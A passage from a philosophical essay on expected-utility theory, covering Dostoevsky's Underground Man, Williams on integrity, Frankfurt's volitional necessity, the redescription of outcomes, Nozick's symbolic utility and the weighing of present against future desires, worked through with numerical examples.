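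If *s* is 4, she takes the canal flat, and by her own values she is right to. She gives up 3 units of comfort for 4 units of independence. If the hill flat had been worth 12, she would have given in, since 7 + 4 is only 11. So enough comfort can outweigh her self-assertion, and we could measure its value with gambles, like the traveller's utility for Bangkok. Suppose the losing prize is a year on her brother's sofa, which is worth 0. If she needs at least a 90% chance of the hill flat before she'll give up the canal flat, then 7 + *s* is 9, and *s* is 2.

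The result also depends on what Leila counts as acting on her own will. Hannon, in *An Analysis of Freedom and Rational Egoism in Notes From Underground*, points out that Chernyshevsky and Dostoyevsky both value freedom but mean different things by it. For Chernyshevsky, a person is free when she acts on her own reason. If Leila checks her brother's figures, finds them right and takes the hill flat because she agrees, then on this view she asserts herself as much as she would by refusing. Both flats therefore get the bonus, and the hill flat scores higher, at 10 + *s* against 7 + *s*. The wish to assert herself favours the canal flat only if asserting herself requires disagreeing with somebody.

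According to step 5, we can't do any of this. The blog post *Dostoevsky on deciding what to do* (Analysis and Synthesis, 2013) defends a version of that step. It allows that defiance could be on the list of advantages, but argues that it could never affect the advice. Suppose the calculation ends with the single instruction "act against this result". Then obeying the instruction means defying it, and vice versa. If the result is instead "eat healthily, move to another city, and act against this result", a person might try to comply with the third instruction by staying where she is. But she could have foreseen that, so the calculation would already have dropped one of the first two instructions, and then the other, leaving only the self-defeating one.

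This is a real difficulty for someone who wants to defy a calculation that includes her wish. Leila, however, wants only to defy her brother's calculation, which left her wish out. Her own ranking can include the wish and put the canal flat first without contradiction. The Underground Man's opponents are in the brother's position, because they drew up their list from economic formulas and statistical averages without asking him what he wanted. A wish to defy even one's own final ranking would be a wish not to maximise, and steps 1 to 4 don't show that people have such a wish.

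The piano-key objection is weaker than it looks, for a similar reason. The narrator imagines a table, like a table of logarithms, that lists what he is going to want. In expected-utility theory, the utilities are derived from the agent's preferences, so if Leila changes her mind about the canal flat, the numbers have to change too. Somebody who knew all her preferences could often predict what she would do, but her friends can also predict that she won't steal from them, and her honesty is still her own. Whether the laws of nature determine her preferences is a question about free will, and a theory of consistent preferences doesn't depend on the answer.

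The objection does count against people who use the theory carelessly. If an official uses only income and health figures to assign utilities to other people's lives, he will leave out the value they put on deciding for themselves, and he may be baffled when they turn down a scheme that would make them richer. He needs more accurate utilities, which he can get only by finding out what those people want.

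### If nothing could make up for it

The Underground Man might deny that any gain could make up for losing independent choice. He says that people want it no matter what they must give up, and Scanlan takes this literally. In a passage that Hannon quotes, Scanlan writes that freedom can't have a relative weight among ranked advantages, because people will sacrifice all the others for it if they must.

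This would give self-assertion lexical priority over everything else, and the problem is the same as for Omar and his road schemes. Leila would have to ignore her doctor whenever doing so made her feel slightly more independent, even if she had pneumonia. The Underground Man claims to live like this. His liver hurts, but he refuses to see a doctor out of spite, although he knows he is injuring only himself.

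In other parts of his life he makes trades like everyone else. He says he worked as a civil servant solely in order to eat. He despised the work but never openly abused it, because it paid his salary, and he resigned as soon as a distant relation left him 6,000 roubles. For years, then, he gave up some of his independence for money, and the inheritance let him afford more independence.

Someone who always defies advice is also very easy to control. Suppose Leila's brother knows that she will take whichever flat he argues against. If he wants her to live on the hill, he only has to argue against the flat there. Her defiance would not stop her from being a piano key. Young finds the same problem in the second part of the novel. The Underground Man invites himself to dinner with old schoolfellows who dislike him, then paces beside their sofa for three hours to show that he can do without them,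 stamping his boots to make sure they notice. Young argues that he can no longer act any other way, and that he needs an audience to be perverse at all, even though he thinks his perversity proves that he is free.

The text also contains a more moderate position. The narrator says he is standing for his caprice and "for its being guaranteed to me when necessary", and he admits that choice can agree with reason and is sometimes praiseworthy when it does. Perhaps he insists on the right to choose badly without needing to exercise it every time. This is a much more attractive thing to want. If Leila's brother offered to sign the lease on the hill flat for her, she might decline and sign the same lease herself the next day, losing a £50 discount. She would end up in the flat he recommended, having paid £50 for the decision to be hers.

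This wish fits the theory easily if we count "the hill flat, which I chose" and "the hill flat, which he chose for me" as different outcomes, though some critics say that distinctions this fine make the theory empty. The wish also has a limit, since Leila would probably let her brother sign if it saved her £5,000.

### Williams on integrity

The Underground Man asserts himself by choosing nothing in particular, so his independence looks childish. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a more sober version of the objection, in which people stand by something they care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), much of his work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart, he criticized utilitarianism, the view that the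 right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, no matter whose it is.

Williams used two examples. George, a chemist, badly needs work and can have a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it and the research will go faster. Jim is visiting a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier, Pedro, will shoot all twenty. According to utilitarianism, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought this was wrong in George's case and probably right in Jim's, but in both he objected to how a utilitarian reaches the answer.

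Williams starts from the fact that people can't simply pursue happiness. They have to want other things, and they become happy by being involved in them. Some of these are what he called *commitments*, for instance to a person, a cause or a career, and someone may build his life around one. A utilitarian will count George's commitment as one satisfaction among all those at stake and find that the others outweigh it, only because another chemist happens to be keen on weapons. Williams says it is absurd to expect George to set aside his convictions whenever other people's projects make the sum come out that way. It would turn him into a channel between everybody's wishes and the best total result. His actions would no longer come from what he believes, and in that literal sense he would lose his integrity.

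Williams had already rejected the likely utilitarian reply, that giving up a commitment is very painful and the calculation should include the pain. If Jim thinks of his horror at shooting a man as an unpleasant feeling, it weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives, and he should ignore it. But to Jim, the horror expresses the thought that shooting the man would be wrong, and he can't find out whether that thought is true by measuring how bad he feels.

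Philosophers still disagree about what exactly the objection is. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Marshall (2025) rejects the common reading, that utilitarianism unfairly alienates people from their deepest desires, and proposes a new reading.

The best defense of expected-utility theory is that it differs from utilitarianism. Suppose total happiness would be 60 if George took the job and 50 if he refused. A utilitarian would have to prefer that he take it. But George's own utility function might give 2 to taking the job and 9 to refusing it, because it represents what he cares about, and he may care more about having no part in weapons research than about how fast it goes. In that case his commitment explains these numbers, and a stranger's enthusiasm for weapons can't override it. He can refuse because the work is vile, without calculating anything, and his choice will still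 be consistent with the theory.

George can also accept a small risk without losing his integrity. Nobody would say he betrayed his principles by joining a paint company just because the government might one day take over its laboratory to make nerve gas.

But the reply doesn't deal with everything Williams said. He wrote that Jim should not start a decision like this by discounting his deepest projects "nor yet merely adding them in", and that he should first try to understand them. For example, Jim has to work out whether he objects to killing people himself or just to their being killed. If he objects just to their being killed, he should shoot, because fewer people will die. Expected-utility theory can represent either attitude, but Jim can't use it to find out which one he has. He can apply it only once he knows what he prefers, and working that out is the hardest part of the decision.

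There is also some tension between having a commitment and being willing to give it up for enough of something else. If George assigns a utility of 9 to refusing the job and 2 to accepting it, some change in the circumstances could raise the second number above the first. Perhaps he would take the job if he could use it to stop a war. Williams can't object to this as such, since he thought Jim should probably shoot, and so accepted that even a strong objection to killing may give way. He objected to treating a commitment as dispensable from the start. A man may know that some emergency could make him leave his wife, and still not regard their marriage as something to keep only until a better offer comes along. The theory allows him this attitude but can't express it, because the same utility function would fit a man who was looking for better offers.

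### What a person can't bring herself to do

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a more extreme case, in which a person finds that she can't do something because of what she cares about. He called this *volitional necessity*. One of his examples is a mother who is tempted to abandon her child and discovers that she can't. She can't because of how much she cares about the child, and about herself as its mother, and probably not because she recognises a duty.

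Another of his examples is Martin Luther, who supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." *Volitional Necessity and Volitional Shift*, which applies the idea to addiction, notes that Luther didn't mean recanting was logically or causally impossible, since he knew he had the capacity to do it. He was also unlike a man with a phobia of flying, who would love to get on the plane but can't. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Book Review: The Importance of What We Care About*, explains that people under volitional necessity don't usually feel overpowered, because the compulsion agrees with their will. Most of us admire this incapacity, and *Here I Stand. About the Weight of Personal Practical Necessity* remarks that we don't regard it as a defect and that it even seems to add weight to the decision.

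Supporters of expected-utility theory can easily answer that the theory ranks the options an agent has. If the mother can't abandon her child, abandoning it isn't one of her options, and she should choose the best of the others. She doesn't violate the axioms by failing to choose something she can't do.

This answer is a little too easy. The mother could walk out of the door, but her feelings for the child stop her. If we take an option off the list whenever an agent's own attitudes rule it out, those attitudes determine both which options are on the list and how they are ranked. We could then excuse almost any odd choice by saying that the agent couldn't have done otherwise. Besides, the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent can rank every gamble between the outcomes, including one that gives the mother £1,000 more if she wins and requires her to abandon the child if she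 loses. She could sign a contract to take this gamble, but everyone would know that she wouldn't honour it if she lost.

She can't walk out on her child, but continuity requires her to tolerate some small risk of the outcome "my child grows up without me", and like other parents she does. If the outcome is instead "I abandon my child", she doesn't risk it in the ordinary way, because it happens only if she does it herself. So her incapacity limits what she can do but not the risks she can take, like the rule against deliberate killing that Omar could adopt.

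Frankfurt didn't think of such limits as a loss of freedom. Experimental Theology's *Toward Post-Cartesian Theology* (2007) quotes his remark that "what we care about is not always up to us". He argued that we need some cares we can't help having, because otherwise our decisions would be arbitrary and our will would be too empty to be our own. The Underground Man holds almost the opposite view. He takes any limit on his will as an insult, even the fact that twice two makes four, and he complains in the first chapter that he has never managed to become anything, "neither a hero nor an insect". Frankfurt's theory would explain why, since a man who cares only about having his own way has no particular goal to pursue.

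*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* challenges the theory by arguing that people can form cares of their own, without choosing arbitrarily, while remaining free to care about something else. If so, the mother's love could be fully hers even if she were able to leave. Her utility function would be the same either way, because what she prefers doesn't depend on whether she could have come to prefer something else.

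## If utility can include anything, does the theory still say anything?

Leila's wish to choose her own flat fits expected-utility theory once we count "the hill flat, which I chose" and "the hill flat, which he chose for me" as different outcomes. Decision theorists call this *redescription*. It can make almost any choice that seems to break the axioms consistent with them. This worries some theorists, because a theory that fits all possible behaviour seems to give no guidance about what to do.

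### Cake and coin tosses

A host offers a guest three slices of cake, and the guest takes the medium one because it would be rude to take the largest. If the host had offered only the small and medium slices, the guest would have taken the small one for the same reason. The economist Amartya Sen (1993) used this kind of case in *Internal Consistency of Choice* to argue that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing something about the chooser's aims, values or norms. The guest prefers medium to small in one choice and small to medium in the other, so we can't fit both choices by assigning utilities to the slices alone.

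We can easily find a utility function that fits his choices if we also describe what he leaves for other people. Suppose the slices are worth 1, 2 and 3 to him as cake, and the embarrassment of taking the largest slice on offer subtracts 4. When all three slices are on offer, they are worth 1, 2 and −1, so he takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices are on offer, they are worth 1 and −2, so he takes the small one.

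In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) describes a case that seems to violate independence. A mother has two children and one indivisible treat. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either of them. If the treat is worth 10 to her whichever child gets it, the toss should also be worth 10, because 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 10 = 10.

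The mother can answer that "my daughter has it after a fair toss" is a better outcome than "my daughter has it because I picked her". If the first is worth 12, and the matching outcome for her son is too, then the toss is worth 12. Suppose the daughter wins, and the son argues that his mother ought to toss again because she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. Under this finer description of the outcomes, she can refuse because the first toss already made it fair.

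### The charge of emptiness

Redescription also makes confused people's choices fit the theory. The diner who paid a penny to go from mushroom pizza back to mushroom pizza could insist that "mushroom that I swapped for onion" is a better outcome than "mushroom that I started with". Omar, who gave safety absolute priority over money, could insist that "nobody died, but I took a risk" is much worse than "nobody died, and I took no risk". None of his choices would then break continuity. So without some limit on redescription, the theory can't show that anyone has to accept a trade-off between values.

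In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) trace this complaint to decision theorists who discussed the early counterexamples. Howard Raiffa objected in 1968 that after redescription "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints the theory becomes empty, both as a description of what people do and a standard for what they should do.

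One reply is that the theory is meant to rule out patterns of choices rather than single choices, which are all compatible with its axioms. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, describes such a pattern as a function that assigns a choice to every menu, and uses an apple, a banana and a coconut as his example. There are three pairs of fruit and one full set, so a person can pick one fruit from each menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. If she is never indifferent between two fruits, only 6 of those patterns fit a ranking, one for each order in which she could rank the fruits, so the theory rules out the other 18.

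But it does so only if an apple is the same option on every menu. If we describe each fruit together with the menu it was chosen from, no option ever appears on two menus, and the theory allows all 24 patterns. The reply therefore needs a rule for when outcomes count as the same.

John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we may treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. It is reasonable to care about rudeness, so the guest may distinguish between taking the largest slice and taking the same slice when a larger one is available. The diner can't give any such reason for caring where his mushroom slice came from, so his preferences really are circular.

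Broome's rule gives sensible verdicts, but somebody has to decide which preferences are reasonable. That gives up expected-utility theory's intended neutrality about people's ends. As Gruene-Yanoff (2011) writes in *Paradoxes of Rational Choice Theory*, a person who is rational in the theory's sense may even want to waste his life.

The philosopher James Dreier raised a different objection, which Baccelli and Mongin endorse. Politeness would make sense of the guest's choices, but that doesn't show he was being polite. He may pick slices carelessly and really be inconsistent. We could deal with this by distinguishing outcomes only when the agent has a preference between them, and the guest can probably tell us whether he does. Someone who makes the choices Allais described would find it much harder to give a useful answer, because she may never have thought of winning nothing as two different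 outcomes.

Describing outcomes in finer detail also creates a technical difficulty. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires a ranking of every gamble, including those that give one prize for certain. Machina's mother would therefore have to rank the option "my daughter has the treat for certain, after a fair toss between the children". No one can offer her this, because the daughter may lose a fair toss. The finer the descriptions, the more the theory relies on preferences between options that nobody could choose.

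### When redescription runs into trouble

Baccelli and Mongin object that people often redescribe only some of the outcomes, tend to save an axiom by leaving it nothing to apply to, and ignore existing theories about the motives they mention. So Baccelli and Mongin develop each redescription into a full theory and see whether it still works.

For the cake example, Baccelli and Mongin use a theory from Bossert and Suzumura's *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (2008), which adds a social norm to the standard account of choice. The norm forbids certain options on each menu, and the agent chooses among the rest. Consistency then requires that if the guest takes the medium slice from three, he also takes it from any smaller selection in which the norm permits it. When there are only two slices, the norm forbids the medium one, so the requirement doesn't apply. They count this as a limited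 success, because they want the axiom to imply the polite choice, not merely allow it. In the numerical version above, the prediction of the guest's second choice comes almost entirely from the assumption about embarrassment rather than from the axioms.

They think the strategy does worse with Allais's problem. Imagine that an urn with 100 numbered balls decides the prizes.

| Option | Balls 1–19 | Ball 20 | Balls 21–100 |
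|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 for certain | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| The gamble against it | £1,200 | £0 | £1,000 |
| 20% chance of £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |
| 19% chance of £1,200 | £1,200 | £0 | £0 |

Many people choose the first option over the second and the fourth over the third. But within each pair, both options pay the same on balls 21–100, so under independence those balls shouldn't affect the choice. The usual redescription treats winning nothing on ball 20 as a different outcome in each pair, because someone will bitterly regret giving up a certain £1,000 in the first pair but feel much less regret in the second.

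In theories of regret, however, regret depends on how what you got on a ball compares with what the other option would have given you on the same ball. On ball 20, the riskier option leaves you £1,000 worse off in both pairs. On balls 1–19, the safer option leaves you £200 worse off in both pairs, which the redescription omits. Since the regrets are the same in both pairs, someone who wants to avoid regret should choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times.

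Disappointment instead comes from comparing what you got with what the same option might have given you on other balls. Suppose every pound below an option's average payout hurts as much as losing a pound. The gamble in the first pair pays £1,028 on average. It has a 1% chance of falling short by £1,028 and an 80% chance of falling short by £28, which takes off £32.68 and leaves £995.32, so the certain £1,000 is better. In the second pair, the same calculation gives £43.32 for the chance of £1,200 and £40 for the chance of £1,000, so the riskier option is better. These are the choices people make, but balls 21–100 now affect them by changing the averages, which independence rules out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that disappointment can explain the choices but not save the axiom, and that the reverse is true of regret.

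The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, replies that there should be no limits on redescription. He thinks the disagreement is mostly verbal. Economists want to predict what people will buy, so they assign utilities to goods and need a theory that some behaviour would contradict. Philosophers want a general account of how to pursue any goals, and they count everything that matters to the agent as part of the outcome. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour fits this second theory, since we can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way.

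He also argues that Broome's rule misdescribes people with silly preferences. Suppose a collector pays £5 to swap a banknote for one with an even serial number, though there is no good reason to care about that. Under Broome's rule, getting either note counts as the same outcome, so he has paid £5 for nothing and failed to maximise expected utility. Schwarz would say that he chose correctly given what he wanted, but that what he wanted was irrational. This description seems better, because the collector made no mistake in getting from his desires to his choice.

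Whether the theory still says anything on Schwarz's view depends on what a utility is. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood distinguishes two interpretations common among decision theorists. On the *formalist* interpretation, a utility function is only a way of writing down a ranking. On the *realist* interpretation, the strength of a person's desires is a fact about her mind, and her choices are evidence of it. If formalists allow unlimited redescription, they can't criticise any choice, because they can always write down a ranking that fits. Realists can still say that the guest made a mistake when he left the largest slice, if he sincerely tells us that he values cake far more than manners and we have other reasons to believe him.

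Redescription also weakens the money-pump argument for the axioms. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) presents the problem as a dilemma. On one side, if an agent values her attitudes to gambles for their own sake, we can't use her behaviour in a series of choices to show that she is irrational, because she may have paid for something she wanted.

### A desire that redescription can't absorb

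The Underground Man could be read as wanting to defy even his own final ranking. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz shows that such a desire causes a contradiction if an outcome can include anything an agent cares about.

Ines can have an apple, which is worth 10 to her, or a banana, which is worth 8. She also wants not to maximise expected utility, so an option gains *k* if another option has higher expected utility. The outcomes are certain, so each option's expected utility is just its utility. We can find her ranking by supposing each possible ranking in turn and checking whether the resulting utilities give the same ranking.

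Let *k* be 1. If the apple is best, the banana gets the bonus and is worth 9. The apple is worth 10, so it is still best, and this answer is consistent. If the banana were best, the apple would get the bonus and be worth 11 to the banana's 8, so the banana would not be best. They can't tie, because then neither would get the bonus and they would be worth 10 and 8. Ines should therefore eat the apple, even though that means maximising.

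Now let *k* be 5.

1. Suppose the apple is uniquely best. Then the banana gets the bonus and is worth 13. The apple is worth only 10, so it isn't best.
2. Suppose the banana is uniquely best. Then the apple gets the bonus and is worth 15. The banana is worth only 8, so it isn't best.
3. Suppose they tie. Then both maximise, neither gets the bonus, and they are worth 10 and 8, so they don't tie.

These are all the possibilities, so no consistent assignment exists. Adding "toss a coin for it" to her options doesn't help, because whichever option is best still gets no bonus and is worth at most 10. The apple would be worth 15 if it weren't best, so it has to be best, but then the banana is worth 13, which is more than the apple.

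The contradiction appears once *k* reaches 2, the difference in value between the two fruits. Schwarz assumes that the desire not to maximise is stronger than the desire for an apple, but he suspects that he doesn't need this assumption. He does need it for this choice, since there is no contradiction when *k* is 1. But if Ines wants not to maximise in general, even a weak desire will lead to a contradiction in some choice. When *k* is 1, for example, a choice between options worth 10 and 9.5 is enough.

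There is no contradiction if this desire is Ines's only one. Each fruit is then worth 0, plus the bonus if it applies. Neither can be uniquely best, because the other would then get the bonus and be worth more. But they can tie at 0, in which case choosing either maximises expected utility. Every choice Ines faces will be a tie like this, so she will always maximise expected utility and never satisfy her one desire.

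### Three ways out

Refusing to admit desires that mention expected utility would remove the contradiction, but somebody could surely have such a desire, and the theory was supposed to apply to whatever ends people have. A gentler restriction gives Ines most of what she wants. Suppose she gets the bonus for defying the ranking she would have had without this desire. That ranking puts the apple first, so the banana gets the bonus and is worth 13, the apple is worth 10, and she eats the banana. Leila was in the same position when she defied her brother's calculation, which had left out her wish to decide for herself.

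Ines may not know her own utilities exactly. Suppose 10 and 8 are only her best guesses, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that the apple has the highest expected utility. The apple is then worth 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5, and the banana is worth 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 10.5. The apple is in fact best, and there is no contradiction as long as she doesn't find out. But if she does this sum herself, she becomes certain that the apple is best, and the banana's value rises to 13. Her opinion could only settle at a 70% chance for the apple, where both fruits are worth 11.5, but once she notices this tie, neither fruit earns the bonus. Schwarz thinks the problem remains when people are uncertain about their own desires, though he doesn't spell out why. Judging by these sums, he seems to be right about anyone who can follow her own reasoning.

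Finally, we could accept the result as a limit on the theory. Schwarz concludes that at least one of Ines's options seems to have no well-defined expected utility. How bad this is depends again on what utility means. For a formalist, Ines's utilities come from her ranking. If she ends up preferring the apple, we can give it the higher number and say that she has failed to satisfy her desire not to maximise. For a realist, the numbers come from the strength of her desires, so she can't use the theory to decide. The problem is therefore worse for the realist, who had the better answer to the charge of emptiness. It is still small, because most people who want to defy something have a particular target, such as a parent or an economist, and we can describe their wish without mentioning their final ranking.

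### Defying a prediction

Viktor always does the opposite of what people tell him he will do. Tea is worth 10 to him, coffee is worth 8, and proving someone wrong adds 5. If you announce that he'll have tea, coffee is worth 13 and tea 10, so he has coffee. If you announce coffee, tea is worth 15 and coffee 8, so he has tea. The numbers are the same as in Ines's case, but they don't produce a contradiction here because you make your prediction before he chooses. "Tea, as predicted" and "tea, contrary to the prediction" are different outcomes, and he ranks them consistently.

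The difficulty is in announcing your prediction, since nothing you announce will be correct. You can still predict him by writing "coffee" on a piece of paper, hiding it, and announcing tea. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a determined contrarian could defeat even a hidden prediction by working out what the predictor would write and doing the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later that each side needs time to finish calculating what the other will do. Either might have enough time against a given opponent, but it doesn't follow that both could have enough at once.

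A forecaster who announces chances can sometimes be right even if Viktor reacts to the forecast. Suppose his chance of having tea is always 100% minus the chance you announce, so that he has it 10% of the time when you announce 90%. Then a forecast of 50% is correct. The economist Herbert Simon proved in 1954 that a published election poll can also be accurate even though voters react to it, provided their reactions don't jump suddenly. A stricter contrarian could still make the 50% forecast wrong by always having tea when you announce it.

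Viktor's case turns into Ines's when he makes the forecast himself. If he works out that he will have tea and wants to prove himself wrong, he switches to coffee, notices that he has switched, and switches back. Schwarz discusses related problems in his post *Decision problems without equilibria*. In some of them, no option looks best once you suppose that you will choose it, and you can't settle into stable indecision either. Schwarz says he isn't sure what to say about them. List's account of choice at least explains why Viktor still has to decide even if he is predictable. The theory is about which of several possible options he should take, and an option can remain possible even if everyone knows he won't take it.

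### Nozick's symbolic utility

Robert Nozick thought some of what people care about should be counted separately from expected utility. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he pointed out that people often do something because of what it stands for. Someone may support a minimum wage because it stands for helping the poor, and may keep supporting it after reading evidence that it doesn't help them. Nozick called the value an act gets this way its *symbolic utility*.

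He proposed that we rank acts by their *decision value*, a weighted sum of the expected utility calculated from what the act would cause, the expected utility calculated from what it would be evidence for, and its symbolic utility. Suppose a council can spend money on a clinic, worth 10 by both of the first two measures, or on a memorial, worth 8 by both. Those measures have a combined weight of 0.8, and symbolic utility has a weight of 0.2. If the clinic's symbolic utility is 0 and the memorial's is 20, the clinic's decision value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The memorial's is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4, so the council should build the memorial.

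Nozick kept symbolic utility separate because he didn't think it had to rise and fall with probability. Going from a 90% chance of something to certainty can mean more to us than going from 80% to 90%, and that difference may disappear when both steps are part of a larger gamble. A similar pattern appears in Allais's problem.

The obvious criticism is that we don't need the extra term. If the memorial means the same to the council however things turn out, we can add the value of that meaning to the utility of each possible outcome. This raises the average by the same amount, so the total is still 10.4, but it is now an ordinary expected utility. On Schwarz's view the meaning belongs in the outcomes anyway, since an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent. Nozick's approach leads to different choices only when the meaning changes with the odds, and a defender of the standard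 theory can redescribe those cases too, with the drawbacks we have already seen.

The weights are another weak point. We can measure ordinary utilities by offering people gambles, but Nozick gave no similar procedure for deciding whether symbolism should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.6. If the weight is high enough, a man who washes his hands all day because it symbolizes washing away guilt is choosing rationally. Nozick knew that symbolic meanings can mislead people, so he needed a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Broome faces the same task with his rule about reasonable preferences.

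Symbolic utility helps Ines somewhat. If eating the banana stands for her independence, it can have the highest decision value while eating the apple has the highest expected utility. She can then eat the banana and, as she wanted, not maximise expected utility, without contradiction. But she might also want not to maximise decision value, and if she wants that strongly enough, the three suppositions about the apple and the banana fail again in the same way.

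## Whose desires should count when present and future desires conflict?

Leila, Ines and Viktor each had a single set of desires to act on. Some ordinary decisions are harder because they change what a person wants. Clara is deciding whether to have a child. She likes her work, her friends and her free weekends, and for now she would rather stay childless. But she has watched friends become parents and come to care more about their children than about anything they gave up, and she expects the same would happen to her.

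Suppose she now values parenthood at 4 and childlessness at 10. If she has a child, she will come to value parenthood at 12. If she doesn't, her values will stay the same, and she will still value childlessness at 10. By her present values she should stay childless, because 10 is more than 4. But if she compares how much she would value each life while living it, she should have the child, because 12 is more than 10. (We'll assume for now that a unit of utility means the same to Clara as a mother as it does to her today.)

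Pettigrew says at the start of his book that he struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt, a decision like Clara's. In a later article, he gives emigration as another example, since research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that migrants' values shift towards those of their new country.

### Only present desires count

On one view, which philosophers trace to David Hume, what it is rational for Clara to do depends on her desires when she acts. Derek Parfit examined this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the *present-aim theory*. The simplest version uses her actual desires. A second uses the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. A third, which Parfit called the critical version, adds that some desires are irrational and that reason may require others, possibly including some concern for her own future.

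Clara's future desires can still matter on this view, but only if she cares about them now. Perhaps she wants to be contented at fifty, whatever contents her by then, and this is why she gives parenthood 4 and not 1. Once she has counted that wish, her future desires give her no further reason to become a parent, so she should stay childless.

Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman makes this view attractive. The nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but foresees that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he begs. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing.

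Most people sympathise with the young man. It would be strange for him to keep the land out of respect for the middle-aged landlord he might become, whose opinions he despises. Clara, however, doesn't despise the mother she might become. She just has different priorities now, so it is less clear why her present ones should settle the matter.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the Humean view, on which only present desires give us reasons, has absurd consequences. MacIntosh (2001) sets them out in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*. I can have a reason to prepare for something I know I won't want to do when the time comes, or to do something today that I'll have a reason to undo tomorrow. I can also have no reason to prepare for something I know I will want. For instance, a man of thirty who doesn't care at all about his old age would have no reason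 to save for it, even though he knows he will want the money.

A Humean can reply that hardly anyone is like this man, because most of us care now about being comfortable later, but that doesn't explain what is wrong with him. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, argues that prudence doesn't need a present desire. Suppose I now want to go to bed at nine, and I know that at nine I will want to watch *Star Trek*. My present desire moves me now, but it may well be the weaker of the two. Piper thinks knowing about the later desire can be enough to make me plan for it.

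MacIntosh defends the Humean view differently, arguing that having a preference usually gives a person a reason to keep it, because she is more likely to get what she wants if she goes on wanting it. An agent who changed her preferences only when her existing ones recommended it would therefore avoid some of the conflicts that worry Nagel. This may be true, but it doesn't help Clara much. Her values would change because she became attached to a baby, whether or not her present values recommended the change, and she has to decide in advance what to do about that.

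### All times count equally

According to the *self-interest theory*, Clara should do whatever would be best for her over her whole life, and no part of her life matters more just because of when it happens. Nagel similarly treats reasons as timeless, so if Clara will have a reason to want something in ten years, she has a reason now to help bring it about. He thought people who ignore their future reasons treat their future selves as less real than their present ones.

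Suppose we measure how good a life is for Clara by averaging how much she values it over time, counting one year with her present values and forty years with her later ones. Parenthood then averages (4 + 40 × 12) ÷ 41, or about 11.8, and childlessness averages 10, so on this measure she should have the child. Her present opinion hardly matters. Even if she hated the idea of parenthood and valued it at −50 now, its average would still be higher, at about 10.5.

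Equal treatment also leads to poor advice for the nobleman. Suppose he values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 2, and his later self reverses these numbers. Equal treatment then implies that he should betray ideals he still holds and keep the land if he expects to spend more years as a conservative than as a socialist.

Past desires raise a similar problem. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to be a musician, but recently lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. If past desires count as much as present ones, her years of wanting to play music are a reason to join the band, even though she no longer cares about music. Most people would tell her to study physics. Someone who agrees, but still gives future desires full weight, has to explain why past desires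 should get less.

Parfit thought the self-interest theory was unstable for a related reason. On this theory, Clara should give no weight to other people's aims except as they affect her own life, because those aims aren't hers. But she should give full weight to aims she doesn't have yet. If she can ask "why should I care about that person's aims?", she can also ask "why should I care now about aims I don't have now?" Moralists can answer both questions by telling her to be impartial between people as well as times, and present-aim theorists can answer both by letting her be partial in both respects. Self-interest theorists need to treat the two questions differently.

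In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) argues for neutrality between times on the grounds that people who prefer pleasures to be near rather than distant, or future rather than past, plan badly and end up less successful than they could have been. But he is asking how to pursue goals we have already settled on. His argument may show that Clara shouldn't prefer a holiday this month to a better one next year, but it doesn't resolve whether she should judge parenthood by the goals she has now or by those she would acquire.

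### Do our values really change?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that we don't need to assume that tastes change. On their account, someone who listens to more and more classical music has built up a skill that lets her get more enjoyment out of each hour of listening. She wanted enjoyment from the start, so she hasn't acquired a new taste.

This account fits many cases well. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and asked why he would want to learn to like it, since he would then eat it, and he hated it. The joke works because he cares about enjoying his food, and he would enjoy broccoli if he came to like it. If Clara's only worry about parenthood were that she finds toddlers boring, we could tell her that her own probably won't bore her.

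If Clara's values change more deeply, it is harder to say what she wants all along. The most likely candidate is "a life that I endorse while I'm living it". By that standard, parenthood scores 12 and childlessness scores 10, so she should have the child. But we would get the same answer if motherhood made her give up every friendship, principle and ambition she has, so long as she approved of the result. Pettigrew objects that someone who is happy to make any change like this doesn't seem to value very much.

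He also describes a novelist, Chinara, who badly wants to have written a book but expects to stop caring about it once she finishes. She will never have the finished book while she still wants it. It still seems reasonable for her to write it, because people can sensibly work towards things they will value less later or won't live to see.

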